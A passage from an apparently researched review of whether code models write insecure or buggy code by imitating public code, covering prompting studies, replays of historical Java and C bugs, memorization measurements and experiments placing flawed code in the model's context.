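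Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, found something similar in cryptography, the subject of the original Codex test. They wrote 150 Python tasks, each in three versions. The first asked for insecure shortcuts, the second gave no security advice, and the third listed good practices to follow. Across seven models, the share of programs with at least one flaw was 76.9%, 74.2% and 71.7% respectively. GPT-4o, which agreed with experts about 86% of the time, checked the programs for 58 kinds of flaw. A program could therefore still count as vulnerable because of another flaw, even if the prompt prevented the one it was aimed at.

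More specific advice has worked better in other studies. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which prompts tailored to the particular CWE cut flaws by up to 77%, and another in which such prompts, combined with general security rules, cut them by 94.5%. If a model can avoid a flaw once someone names it, it already had the skill to avoid it. A general request for security may fail because the model does not work out which danger applies, which is partly a failure of skill even if the model has all the relevant facts.

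### Knowing about a flaw and writing it anyway

In *Broken by Default*, the models reviewed 89 of their own proven flaws and caught 70. Scores ranged from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not use it when they write code.

The models in this experiment reviewed no clean code, so a model that called every program vulnerable would score 100%. Rahman and colleagues did measure false alarms, but with these held at 12% of the secure programs, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged only 21% of the insecure ones. The rate is low partly because some of their security tests enforce requirements that the task never states, which no reviewer could guess from the code.

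A fairer test is to compare safe and unsafe programs for the same task. Rahman and colleagues took cases where a model had written both. They measured how likely the model was to reproduce each program when told to review it for security, compared with when told to review it for style, and picked the program whose likelihood the security instruction lowered least. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, this method picked a secure program 76% of the time, against 53% by chance. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, it did so 50% of the time, against 56% by chance. The larger model evidently contained some information about security that it had not used when writing the code. The smaller one showed no sign of this by the same method, so its flaws may come from lacking that information, even where they look the same as the larger model's.

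For the more capable models, the gap between writing and reviewing is evidence that they don't write insecure code out of ignorance. It is only weak evidence that they are imitating public code, because other causes would produce the same gap. Post-training may never have rewarded adding security checks, or the request may not have prompted the model to use what it knows about security. Finding a mistake when asked to look for one is also generally easier than avoiding it while working on something else.

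Models that reason before they answer provide an example of this last problem. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where Qwen3.6 had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. The model's reasoning included the fact that # and ? would make a prefix invalid, but the check it wrote covered only slashes and empty prefixes, so an attacker could use # to redirect the request to another site. This looks like a capability error, because the model failed to apply a rule it had produced earlier in the same answer. Across six such models, between 5% and 61% of working programs were insecure even when the reasoning mentioned security, depending on the model and the test.

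To tell a habit from pretraining apart from an effect of post-training, one would have to run the same review on base models.

### Why the rates do not measure public code

The 40% figure comes from scenarios that Pearce and colleagues chose because a flaw was likely, but people often cite it as if it described all code that Copilot writes, or even all code on GitHub. Suppose 5% of the functions a programmer needs carry this kind of risk, and the model gets 40% of those wrong. Then 2% of all its functions would have such a flaw. Nobody can work out the real figure from the scenario tests, because they do not measure how often risky situations come up in ordinary work.

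The rate of insecure code also depends more on the choice of scenarios than on the choice of model. Han and colleagues got very different results from the same six models on two sets of tasks. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the task accounted for 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, and the model for 6%. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) reports a rate of 66% when the requirements were ambiguous and 52% when security openly conflicted with function. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), whose rate is at the high end, tested seven older models on 81 Python prompts and used CodeQL and GPT-4o to look for any flaw.

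| Test | What the researchers counted | Share insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, 2021 | Valid programs with the one flaw that the scenario targets | about 40% |
| *Broken by Default*, 2026 | All programs, by pattern and solver | 48–62% |
| *Security of LLM-generated Code*, 2026 | Snippets with any flaw | at least 73% |
| Han and colleagues, 2026, CWEval tasks | Working programs that fail a security test | 13–36% |
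| Han and colleagues, 2026, SecCodeBench tasks | Working programs that fail a security test | 43–61% |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2026, two frontier models | Working programs that fail a security test | 6–8% |

Different models fail on the same tasks, which could be a sign of imitation, since they learned from much the same public code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an analysis of some 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which made broadly the same errors at similar rates. Rahman and colleagues found that flaws also recur within a model. In 86% of cases where a working program was insecure, so were all the other working programs the model had written for that task at the same temperature. A widespread habit in the training data would produce this pattern, but so would a task that is hard for every model or a prompt that leaves out the security requirement.

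Pearce and colleagues' counting method makes the comparison with public code harder still. They removed duplicates, so their rate is a share of distinct programs. If Copilot's safe programs were nearly identical and its unsafe ones varied, the rate would overstate how often it wrote unsafe code. They also took 28 of the 54 scenarios in the first experiment from CodeQL's examples and documentation, and 9 from MITRE's. Both sources describe mistakes that people are known to make, so the scenarios, like the analysers' rules, favour faults that resemble human ones.

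Above all, to claim that the model mirrors public code, we need to know how often people leave the same flaws in the same scenarios. A rate of 40% for programmers would at least be consistent with imitation, but a rate of 10% would mean that the model had made things worse and that something besides copying had to explain it. Pearce and colleagues had no such rate, and they warned readers not to judge the security of GitHub's code from their results, even though they suspected that Copilot repeats the bugs most visible there.

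Few studies since then have supplied one. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, come closest. They took human-written functions from more than 34,000 GitHub projects and had three families of models write their own versions from each function's description. They checked the resulting 787,562 pairs in Python, Java and C with Semgrep. In Python and Java, the models' code had more security findings than the human code, and more severe ones, although the models' functions were only about half as long. In C, the models' code had fewer high-severity memory findings than the human code.

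The models' rates were sometimes above the human rate and sometimes below it. The models may still have been imitating human code, because a model that favours the most common pattern can end up above or below the human rate depending on the context, and the study's totals do not separate the contexts. The pairs are also imperfect, since the human functions may rely on checks elsewhere in their projects, while the models saw only a description.

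## Replaying places where programmers once made a known mistake

The version history of a public project records programmers' mistakes and the later corrections. To replay a mistake, researchers take the file as it was when it contained the bug, delete the faulty line and everything after it, and have a model continue from there. They then compare the model's line with the bug and the fix. Unlike an invented scenario, each of these tests includes what a real programmer wrote in the same place.

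In one Java program, a programmer had to read two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, and wrote the first line below for `p2`. Somebody later replaced it with the second line.

```java
iterator2 = p1.getPathIterator(null);   // the old bug
iterator2 = p2.getPathIterator(null);   // the fix
```

In a replay described in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, GPT-3.5 continued this file and wrote `p1` again. It may have memorized the faulty file, or it may have made the same mistake independently by repeating the pattern for the first shape without changing the number.

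### Simple bugs in Java

*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) ran this test on ManySStuBs4J, a public collection of bugs from popular Java projects. A "simple, stupid bug", or SStuB, is a mistake in a single statement, such as a wrong variable name or a missing condition, with a small fix within that statement. These bugs occur about once in every 1,600 lines. The researchers excluded bugs whose fixes came with other changes to the file, because those changes, such as a new variable, could have revealed the answer. After they removed duplicates, 16,899 bugs remained.

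Each model wrote one 64-token completion per site. A completion counted as a match only if it contained the whole buggy statement or the whole corrected one, ignoring spaces. The bug/patch ratio is the number of matches with the bug divided by the number of matches with the fix. All the models date from 2021 and 2022, so the results are dated.

| Model | Old bug | Later fix | Neither | Bug/patch ratio |
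|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder, 160 million parameters | 3,429 | 1,635 | 11,835 | 2.10 |
| PolyCoder, 2.6 billion | 3,924 | 2,096 | 10,879 | 1.87 |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 3,709 | 1,911 | 11,279 | 1.94 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 4,299 | 3,296 | 9,304 | 1.30 |
| Codex, smaller model | 3,775 | 1,833 | 11,291 | 2.06 |
| Codex, largest model | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 | 1.96 |

The largest Codex model wrote the old bug at 26% of the sites and the fix at 13%. In the CodeGen family, the ratio of old bugs to fixes fell as the models grew, but the largest model still wrote 16% more of the old bugs than the smallest, along with 72% more of the fixes. Larger models were better at guessing what a programmer would write in a given place, including the mistakes. If the old bugs came purely from lack of skill, larger models should write fewer of them, although some of the increase probably comes from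 sites where the smallest model wrote nothing usable.

At 60% of the sites, the largest Codex model matched neither the bug nor the fix, so the often-quoted finding that Codex writes twice as many bugs as fixes covers only the other 40%. Jesse and colleagues checked 401 of the non-matching completions by hand and judged about 90% of them wrong. About 5% were the fix written differently, and 3% were the bug written differently. If those shares hold for all the non-matches, the bug/patch ratio drops from 1.96 to about 1.75. Codex would also have written about 9,200 lines that were wrong in some other way, nearly twice the number that repeated the old bug. Calling these lines wrong is harsh, since the code above the cut often doesn't show what the programmer wanted to do next, and the three raters agreed only fairly well.

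### Telling the model what the line is for

Jesse and colleagues then gave the models a hint by inserting a short comment just above the missing line. Another model wrote the comment to describe the corrected code. In another run, they based the comment on the buggy code instead, to imitate a programmer who has misunderstood the task.

| Model | Ratio without a comment | Comment based on the fix | Comment based on the bug |
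|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder, 2.6 billion | 1.87 | 1.45 | 2.13 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 1.30 | 1.10 | 1.54 |
| Codex, smaller model | 2.06 | 1.10 | 1.78 |
| Codex, largest model | 1.96 | 1.03 | 1.56 |

When given a comment based on the fix, the largest Codex model wrote the fix at 5,149 sites, up from 2,267 without it. It also wrote the old bug more often, at 5,329 sites, up from 4,452. The comment mainly helped it write the statement that belonged there, in either its fixed or its buggy version. At several thousand sites, then, Codex could write the correct line and lacked only the information about what the line should do, so its failure there is hard to blame on bad habits in public code.

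A comment based on the fix can also give the answer away, so the run with misleading comments is an important check. PolyCoder and CodeGen did worse with misleading comments than with none, but both Codex models still did better. Jesse and colleagues suspect that any comment steers Codex towards the well-commented, more reliable part of its training data. If so, Codex is using the comment as evidence about who wrote the file. The comments might equally help just by indicating roughly what the line is about. When the prompt contained the old bug together with its fix, the largest Codex model wrote the bug at 6,565 sites and the fix at 6,055, more of both than with any other prompt.

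Codex assigned about the same probability to completions that matched a bug as to completions that matched a fix. Earlier work had found buggy lines less predictable than their fixes. The two findings are compatible because Jesse and colleagues compared only lines that Codex had generated, and a model mostly generates code to which it assigns high probability. Old bugs to which Codex assigned low probability therefore rarely entered the comparison.

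The bugs that Codex repeated had also lasted longer in their projects. Programmers had taken a median of 265 commits (saved changes to the project) to fix them, compared with 106 for bugs where Codex wrote the fix and 121 where its code matched neither the bug nor the fix. Jesse and colleagues worry that such bugs will be hard to get rid of if Codex spreads them. The difference is ambiguous evidence of imitation. A bug that survives longer has more time to end up in training data, but it may have survived because it looks like correct code, which would also make a model likely to write it.

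### Old vulnerabilities in C and C++

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, tested Copilot at places where programmers had introduced security flaws. From a collection of publicly reported vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, they took the 153 most recent that had been fixed by a change in one place. They prepared the files in a different text editor so that Copilot couldn't see the answers, then accepted its top suggestion where each file was cut off.

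Copilot's code was identical to the vulnerable code in 35 cases and to the fix in 31. Three programmers then reviewed the other 87 without knowing which version was which, and moved 16 to the vulnerable group and 8 to the fixed group. In total, Copilot repeated the old flaw in 51 cases (33%), wrote the fix in 39 (25%) and did neither in 63 (41%). The difference between the number of flaws and fixes is small enough that it could be due to chance.

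Copilot's results varied with the type of flaw, though the counts are tiny. For a family of weaknesses that includes improper input validation (CWE-20), it repeated the flaw 10 times and never wrote the fix. For weaknesses in handling resources such as memory, it repeated the flaw 26 times and wrote the fix 26 times. For null pointers and integer overflow, it wrote the fix somewhat more often than the flaw.

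Part of this pattern probably comes from where the researchers cut the files. Many validation flaws are missing checks. For these, the prompt stopped where the check should have been, so Copilot repeated the flaw if it went straight to the program's next step. In the null-pointer example that Asare and colleagues give, the prompt already ended with `if`, so Copilot only had to finish the check the programmer had begun, and it did so correctly. Omitting a check that nothing in the file calls for is therefore only weak evidence that a model has learned the flaw.

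Copilot also did better on more recent flaws. It wrote the fix at 16% of the sites whose flaw became public in 2017, 26% for 2018 and 41% for 2019, while the share where it repeated the old flaw stayed at around a third. Asare and colleagues found no definite evidence that it was reciting its training data. They point out that, according to GitHub, Copilot copied passages of more than 150 characters only about 1% of the time, but 43% of its suggestions in this test exactly matched the project's old or corrected code. GitHub's figure is an average, however, and in this test Copilot was completing real files from public projects, which is when a model is most likely to reproduce code from its training data.

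### A famous benchmark and newer bugs

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* used Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs used since 2014 to test tools for finding and repairing bugs. It kept 546 bugs that programmers had fixed by changing existing lines, and compared the first line each model wrote with the buggy and fixed versions. If a line matched neither exactly, the study assigned it to the version it resembled more, using a score based on shared characters and the number of edits needed to make them match. It put lines unlike both versions in a separate group. As a control, the models also completed 546 ordinary lines of the same kinds, mostly from the same files.

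| Model | Exact fix | Exact old bug | Nearer the fix | Nearer the bug | Exact match on ordinary lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 151 | 152 | 26 | 32 | 183 |
| GPT-3.5 | 125 | 91 | 101 | 87 | 248 |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 59 | 107 | 95 | 163 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 57 | 42 | 76 | 105 | 142 |
| Gemma-7B | 34 | 18 | 88 | 102 | 101 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 31 | 27 | 64 | 88 | 85 |
| CodeGen-350M | 30 | 26 | 97 | 119 | 91 |

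Counting exact and near matches together, the models averaged 151 correct and 149 buggy completions. The sorting method explains much of this even split. A bug and its fix often differ by only a few characters, so a line that resembles one resembles the other almost as much, and how it gets sorted may be close to chance. Ten volunteers mostly agreed with the sorting, but nobody ran the code. The exact matches are more informative, with 495 fixes and 415 bugs. Only GPT-4o wrote the exact bug more often than the exact fix, by one case.

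The study's title comes from another figure, the share of buggy completions that were identical to the old bug. This was 83% for GPT-4o, 51% for GPT-3.5, 38% for GPT-4, and between 15% and 29% for the four open models. The study's headline average is 44%, but its pooled counts give 40%. GPT-4o's correct completions were also identical to the fix 85% of the time, so the 83% does not mean that it prefers bugs. It tended to write either one of the two historical lines exactly or something quite different.

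GPT-4o was also the exception in the control. It exactly reproduced the bug or the fix at 303 of the 546 bug sites, but only 183 of the ordinary lines. The other six models all matched more ordinary lines than bug sites, even though a bug site offers two lines to match instead of one. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o had learned the benchmark itself, which many websites and papers reproduce with bug and fix side by side.

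Bugs from a newer collection support this reading. ConDefects contains faults from October 2021 to September 2023, which models are less likely to have seen, though GPT-4o appeared in 2024 and may know some of them. Only 21% of GPT-4o's buggy completions on ConDefects (117 of 567) were identical to the old bug, and it wrote the exact fix far more often, 212 times. For Gemma-7B, 19% of buggy completions were identical to the old bug, compared with 15% on Defects4J. GPT-4o exactly matched either the bug or the fix at 55% of Defects4J sites but only 17% of the newer ones, while Gemma went from 10% to 14%. Gemma's results suggest that the newer bugs are not harder to match, so GPT-4o's rate probably fell mostly because it had memorized fewer of them. A model may match around 15% of sites when it has to write the line afresh.

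DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, produced 192 correct and 178 buggy completions on Defects4J, and 65 of the buggy ones were identical to the original bug. Reasoning did not change the balance between correct and buggy completions, at least in this model from early 2025. Current models are much stronger, but Defects4J is a well-known benchmark and has also had more time to spread through their training data.

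### The sites are all places where somebody failed

Each of these datasets contains only places where a programmer made a mistake, so the human error rate is 100% and any model will seem to do better than people. Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers because it repeated only a third of the flaws. Jesse and colleagues similarly credit Codex with avoiding 13% of the bugs. Neither result shows that using the model would reduce the number of bugs, because the datasets leave out the places where the programmer wrote correct code and the model would have made a mistake.

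The selection also makes a model look more prone to bugs than it is. Suppose programmers write a certain kind of statement in 10,000 places. In 9,500 of them the right version is obvious, and 1% of programmers get it wrong. The other 500 are tricky, and 60% get it wrong.

| Kind of place | Places | Chance of the bug | Sites in the bug dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 9,500 | 1% | 95 |
| Tricky | 500 | 60% | 300 |

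Programmers make the mistake in 395 of the 10,000 places, or about 4%. A model that imitated them perfectly would have the same error rate. But a replay tests it only at the 395 sites in the dataset, 300 of which are tricky, and there it would write the bug 46% of the time. If the model always wrote the more likely version, it would write the bug at all 300 tricky sites and the fix at the other 95, a bug/patch ratio of 3.2. But its error rate across all 10,000 places would be only 5%.

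A ratio of 2, such as Codex's, is therefore compatible with a model that rarely makes these mistakes in ordinary work. The ratio is still informative, because if human slips were random, nothing would lead a model to repeat them, and it would write the fix nearly every time. Codex and the programmers went wrong in the same places, so something about those places misled both. The model may have learned a bad habit from similar code. The context could also make the wrong line look right, as in the example with the two shapes, or the correct line could depend on a fact in another file.

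The control in *LLMs are Bug Replicators* shows that models reproduce ordinary lines more often than corrected ones, so the bug sites are harder. But it does not measure how many of the failures on ordinary lines were bugs, so it does not solve the problem. A fair comparison would need equally tricky sites where programmers got the line right the first time, and a check that can recognise new mistakes as well as the original one.

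### Whether the model had seen the bug

The training data may also have included the answers, which could bias the result in either direction. Programmers had fixed every bug in Jesse and colleagues' dataset by February 2019, and OpenAI collected the training data for Codex in 2020 or later. Jesse and colleagues argue that if Codex's training data included these projects, it most likely contained the corrected files, which makes the number of bugs Codex wrote more surprising. Their argument assumes that public code no longer contained the old versions, but copies of a file can stay unfixed for years.

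In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) took the same 16,899 sites and searched for both versions of each line in The Stack v2, the public dataset used to train the StarCoder2 models. They then had five open base models, including three sizes of StarCoder2, complete the code, with five attempts per site. They also measured how predictable the two versions were to each model. The last column below uses perplexity, which is based on the average loss per token.

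| What the search found | Sites | Cases where StarCoder2-7B found the fix more predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 (67%) | 57% |
| Only the fix | 2,335 (14%) | 62% |
| Both versions | 2,169 (13%) | 51% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 (7%) | 44% |

Training exposure seems to shift which version the model treats as more likely, with a difference of 18 percentage points between sites where the training data contained only the fix and those where it contained only the bug. Exposure also affected the completions, with the models repeating bugs most often where the data contained only the bug and least often where it contained neither version. Having only the fix in the data barely helped them write it.

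The models wrote the bug more often than the fix in all four groups, including the two thirds of sites where the search found neither version. Memorizing the particular line cannot explain the bugs at those sites. The three sizes of StarCoder2 behaved alike, so a larger model did not help within that range.

Length may partly explain why a model can write the bug more often even when it finds the fix more predictable. Perplexity averages over tokens, but to match a statement exactly a model has to get every token right, and a longer statement gives it more chances to get one wrong. Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that the fixes tend to be longer than the bugs. Forgetting a condition, for instance, makes a line shorter. They also suggest that the bugs are natural to write, since programmers wrote them and they got past whatever tests and reviews the project had.

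On a different measure, which compares the least probable token in each version, StarCoder2-7B favoured the fix in 68% of cases where the data contained only the fix, and in 78% where it contained only the bug. Al-Kaswan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned something about correctness beyond which version appeared in the data. But exposure to the bug should not strengthen a preference for the fix, so the difference may have more to do with which kinds of bugs fall into each group.

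The groups also differ in how long their bugs lasted. Programmers took an average of 14,152 commits to fix a bug when the data contained only the buggy version, three times as many as when it contained neither version. Long-lived bugs may be more natural mistakes, which a model would write more often whether or not it had seen them. The search matches stretches of 50 characters, so it may miss the few characters where bug and fix differ. It also doesn't count the same mistake with different variable names as a match, so even a very common mistake can go undetected. The result rules out recitation at most sites, but it leaves open whether the models learned the habit from similar code.

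### How much code models store

Some models have memorized parts of the bug benchmarks. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) found that 80% of the projects in Defects4J are also in The Stack. They gave models the beginnings of corrected files and checked whether the models predicted the next five tokens exactly. A CodeGen model with 6 billion parameters succeeded 82% of the time. On Java projects from 2024, which the models had probably not seen, the average across models was 47%. In one case, CodeGen reproduced the rest of a corrected passage word for word, including the comments.

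The 47% is as informative as the 82%. Code is so repetitive that a model can often predict a short stretch of an unfamiliar file exactly. Half of the statements in Jesse and colleagues' dataset were 25 tokens or shorter, so exactly matching one of them is much weaker evidence of memorization than matching a whole function.

Ramos and colleagues found less sign of memorisation in Llama 3.1, which was trained on about 30 times as many tokens as the CodeGen model. Newer models can still memorise fixes, however. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) mention in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* that OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports, after finding that frontier models could reproduce the official fixes almost word for word. In these cases memorisation makes a model look better at avoiding bugs than it is.

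Estimates of how much code models store in general range from under 1% to over half, depending on which code the researchers test. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had CodeParrot, a small Python model, write 20,000 passages and looked for stretches of at least six lines that also occurred in its training data. They excluded shorter matches because lines like `a = 1` are so common that a match could be a coincidence. About 57% of the passages contained a copied stretch. Most copies were of licence notices and import statements, which thousands of files share, but one was a database query that inserted a user's ID directly into the command, a flaw that allows SQL injection.

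Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tested Java passages that occurred more than three times in the training data. Given 250 tokens of each passage, StarCoder2-15B reproduced the next 50 exactly in 54.9% of cases. After further training on other Java files, the rate fell to 23.5%. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports a similar rate, 47%, for a CodeGen model, again on passages chosen because they looked easy to extract. These rates were measured on code that many files repeat, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would reproduce a line that one project contained for a few months.

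Meeus and colleagues tested more ordinary code, choosing functions of 10 to 50 lines that contained some meaningful logic. They compared each model with an earlier version that had not yet had its final training on those functions. Only 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions were reproduced nearly word for word by the later version but not the earlier one. The comparison was needed, since in some languages the earlier version already reproduced more than that, up to 4.3% in Rust, either because it had seen the code before or because the code was easy to guess.

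They then ran the functions and found that another 0.3% to 3.4% had completions that behaved like the original but were written differently. In one, the model had reproduced a set of fixed values for particular cities in completely reorganised code. This happened most with functions that had many similar functions in the training data, an average of 83 in Python compared with 14 for functions the model did not reproduce. Models can evidently learn what code does from many differently written examples. If those examples share a bug, a model could presumably learn that too, and a replay that compares text would miss it.

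These rates are far below the 26% of sites where Codex wrote the old bug. Codex may have reproduced more than a few of those bugs from memory, since a single statement is easier to recall than a whole function and Codex was a larger model trained on popular projects. But the open models wrote more bugs than fixes even at sites missing from their training data. So models probably write most of these simple bugs without recalling them from training data, for some of the same reasons that the programmers did.

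## Experiments that put flawed code in the context

Models often go wrong where programmers went wrong, but replaying old bugs doesn't show why both go wrong there. For a more direct test, researchers give a model the same task twice, once after sound code and once after flawed code, and compare the results. Since nothing else changes, any consistent difference must come from the flawed code.

If a model treats mistakes in its context as evidence of a careless author, it should do worse after flawed code. But flawed code can also make the task harder, in which case even a model that doesn't imitate the flaws would fail more often. The experiments differ greatly in how well they rule out this second explanation.

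### Buggy examples in front of Codex

For their 2021 paper on Codex, Chen and colleagues wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each of 30 HumanEval problems. They then had Codex attempt 158 HumanEval tasks in three conditions, with three correct example solutions in the prompt, three buggy ones, or none. The example problems were drawn at random from the 30 and never included the task being attempted.

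The bugs were of a kind that lets a program run but give a wrong answer, such as counting one step too far or mistyping a character. One function had to sort the letters within each word of a sentence:

```python
# Correct: sorts the letters of each word, i
return " ".join(["".join(sorted(list(i))) for i in s.split(" ")])

# Buggy: sorts the letters of the whole sentence, s, every time
return " ".join(["".join(sorted(list(s))) for i in s.split(" ")])
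```

Codex solved fewer tasks when the prompt contained buggy examples than when it contained correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. In some runs, the prompt also contained the instruction "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". This helped a little but did not close the gap. Codex also did better with correct examples than with none.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, notes that the larger models still wrote more correct code after buggy examples than the smaller models did. The gap between a model's results after clean examples and after buggy ones grew with model size. Some of that growth may only reflect the larger models' higher starting scores. The smallest Codex model solved 2% of HumanEval tasks on the first attempt and the largest solved 28.8%. If buggy examples reduced each model's successes by a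 quarter, the gap would be half a percentage point for the smallest model and about seven points for the largest. A growing gap is therefore weak evidence that larger models are easier to mislead.

### Misalignment or accurate prediction

Chen and colleagues described both this result and Codex's weak encryption settings as misalignment. By their definition, a misaligned model is able to write better code and to detect when the user wants it. As evidence that Codex could write better code, they cited its higher success rate after clean examples. For the second condition, they assumed, without testing it, that a little further training would teach Codex to recognise the instruction to write correct code. They expected the problem to persist or get worse as models grew.

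*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) offers some indirect evidence that the skill a model shows after clean examples is still present after flawed ones. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave language models correct or incorrect worked examples and read off the answer that each successive layer would have given. In the early layers, the two kinds of examples led to similar answers. After a certain layer, accuracy kept falling if the examples were wrong. Some components in the late layers were copying false information from the examples, and switching off those components reduced the drop in accuracy. In such cases the model has computed a better answer than the one it gives. However, the study covered general language tasks rather than code.

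*Inverse Scaling* classifies the Codex result as "unwanted imitation", because buggy code in the training data is likely to be followed by more buggy code. On this view, the model has correctly continued a buggy file, and the problem is that people use a predictor as an assistant.

The two readings are compatible, since one compares Codex's output with what the user wanted and the other with what training rewarded. Chen and colleagues thought Codex was better described as trying to continue the prompt than as trying to help. But if the prediction reading is right, the extra bugs should also match what follows buggy code in real files. Testing this would require knowing how often a buggy function on GitHub is followed by another, which Chen and colleagues did not measure.

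Newer work outside programming partly supports the earlier forecast about model size. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models working through a long task make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and this happens in larger models too. But Qwen3 models did not show the effect when they reasoned before answering, even if every earlier answer in the context was wrong.

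### Failures that the given code forces

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, report much larger effects, but their experiment measures something else. They put the flaw inside the very function that the model had to finish. They took reference solutions to HumanEval problems and replaced one operator with its opposite, such as `+` with `-` or `>=` with `<`. They kept the change only if the altered program failed a test, and then cut the program off somewhere after the changed operator. This gave 1,896 partial programs from 107 problems. Here is one in simplified form:

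```python
def below_zero(operations):
    """Return True if the account balance ever falls below zero."""
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance -= op        # the original has +=
```

The usual way to finish the function is to return `True` if `balance < 0`. After the changed line, that code reports an overdraft for someone who has only deposited money.

The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all tests on the first attempt. All four models are from 2022 and are small by current standards.

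| Model | Clean start | Flawed start | No start, only the description | Flawed start, suspect line rewritten first | Flawed start, whole program repaired afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 43.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 14.1 | 22.5 |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 24.9 | 23.6 |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 9.1 | 22.7 |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 16.4 | 25.2 |

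The models did worse with a flawed start than with no start. As with Codex, the success rate fell by more percentage points for the larger model in each family. But the larger models lost a slightly smaller share of their successes. The larger CodeGen model lost 94%, compared with 98% for the smaller one. Whether flawed context harms larger models more can therefore depend on the measure used.

To repair the buggy start, Dinh and colleagues had a model find the line containing the least likely token, relative to the model's own choice, and rewrite that line. This recovered about 42% of the loss for the larger CodeGen model. But the method also sometimes rewrote correct lines, which lowered the pass rate on clean starts from 54.9% to 49.6%.

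Repair worked much less well on real mistakes. Dinh and colleagues collected 292 pairs of programs from programming contests, each pairing a rejected submission with the same person's later, accepted one. They gave models the first half of each program to complete. The larger CodeGen model's completions passed 37.8% of the time when it started from the accepted half and 4.3% when it started from the rejected half. Rewriting the suspect line raised the lower rate to only 7.2%, while deleting most of the rejected half raised it to 8.6%. Real submissions can contain several bugs, and those bugs are subtler than a reversed operator.

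These drops mostly don't show that the models wrote worse code after seeing bad code. Dinh and colleagues inspected the larger CodeGen model's failures and found that in 90% of cases its usual completions had not changed. The model continued as if the operator were correct, and the changed line then made the finished program fail. It was writing what normally follows in public code, which would often have been correct after the original line.

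Failures in these experiments are of two kinds. A flaw is forced if the program fails because of the code that came with the task, and the model's lines would have worked after a clean version of that code. A flaw is added if the model makes a new mistake that nothing in the given code requires. To tell them apart, one can paste the model's completion after the clean version and run the tests again. If the program passes, the flaw was forced. Most of the failures Dinh and colleagues inspected appear to be forced. The extra failures in the Codex experiment were all added, because the buggy examples were separate functions that the new function did not use.

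"Forced" is a little strong for some of these cases. A model could finish `below_zero` correctly by checking for `balance > 0`, and Dinh and colleagues found a few completions that compensated for a changed operator in a similar way. A model that doesn't do this has failed to notice and work around a bug, which is more a capability error than an imitated defect. In other cases no completion can be correct, for instance when the given half of a contest program has already printed a wrong answer. The models also could not edit the code they were given, whereas current coding agents can.

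However, models can also keep bugs in code they are free to edit. In *Coding in a Bubble?*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked four models to adapt reused code to a new program and let them change any of it. The reused code contained a bug that only mattered in the new program. In one example, the code combined two status flags with `+` where the program needed the bitwise operator `|`. Adding works for flags 1 and 2, but adding flag 1 to itself gives 2, which is a different flag. GPT-4o kept the `+` and gave it a probability of nearly 100%. When the researchers replaced the operator with a blank, or with an obviously wrong `-`, GPT-4o wrote the correct one.

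GPT-4o evidently had the skill, but the plausible mistake misled it. The best model, Kimi-K2, fixed 52% of the 3,683 bugs in the benchmark, and the bugs lowered the models' performance by up to 30%. The models often copied the bug into their answer unchanged. They had not introduced these bugs, but they could have removed them.

*Comment Traps* (2025) reports that flawed code that had been commented out led GitHub Copilot and Cursor to write more defective code. Commented-out code never runs, so it cannot force new code to be flawed. The tools did more than copy it, sometimes completing a flaw that was only partly present.

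### A null result from 2025

*SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of security in AI coding tools, included its own experiment, which came to the opposite conclusion. The experiment used 200 C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities, covering 75 CWEs, and the patched version of each. Six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received either the vulnerable or the patched version and then wrote a new function. A language model judged whether the new function had the same type of weakness.

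Depending on the model, between 40.5% and 50% of the new functions had the weakness when the context contained patched code, and between 45% and 53% when it contained vulnerable code. The increase ranged from 1.0 percentage point for GPT-4o to 5.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no increase was statistically significant (p > 0.31). Wu and colleagues conclude that models do not learn vulnerabilities from the code they see in context.

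That conclusion is stronger than the data support. With 200 functions in each group and rates near 50%, a difference must be at least about 10 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the experiment would usually miss a true effect of 5 points. All six models also did slightly worse after vulnerable code, which one would not expect if the effect were zero, although the six results are not independent because the models worked from the same functions.

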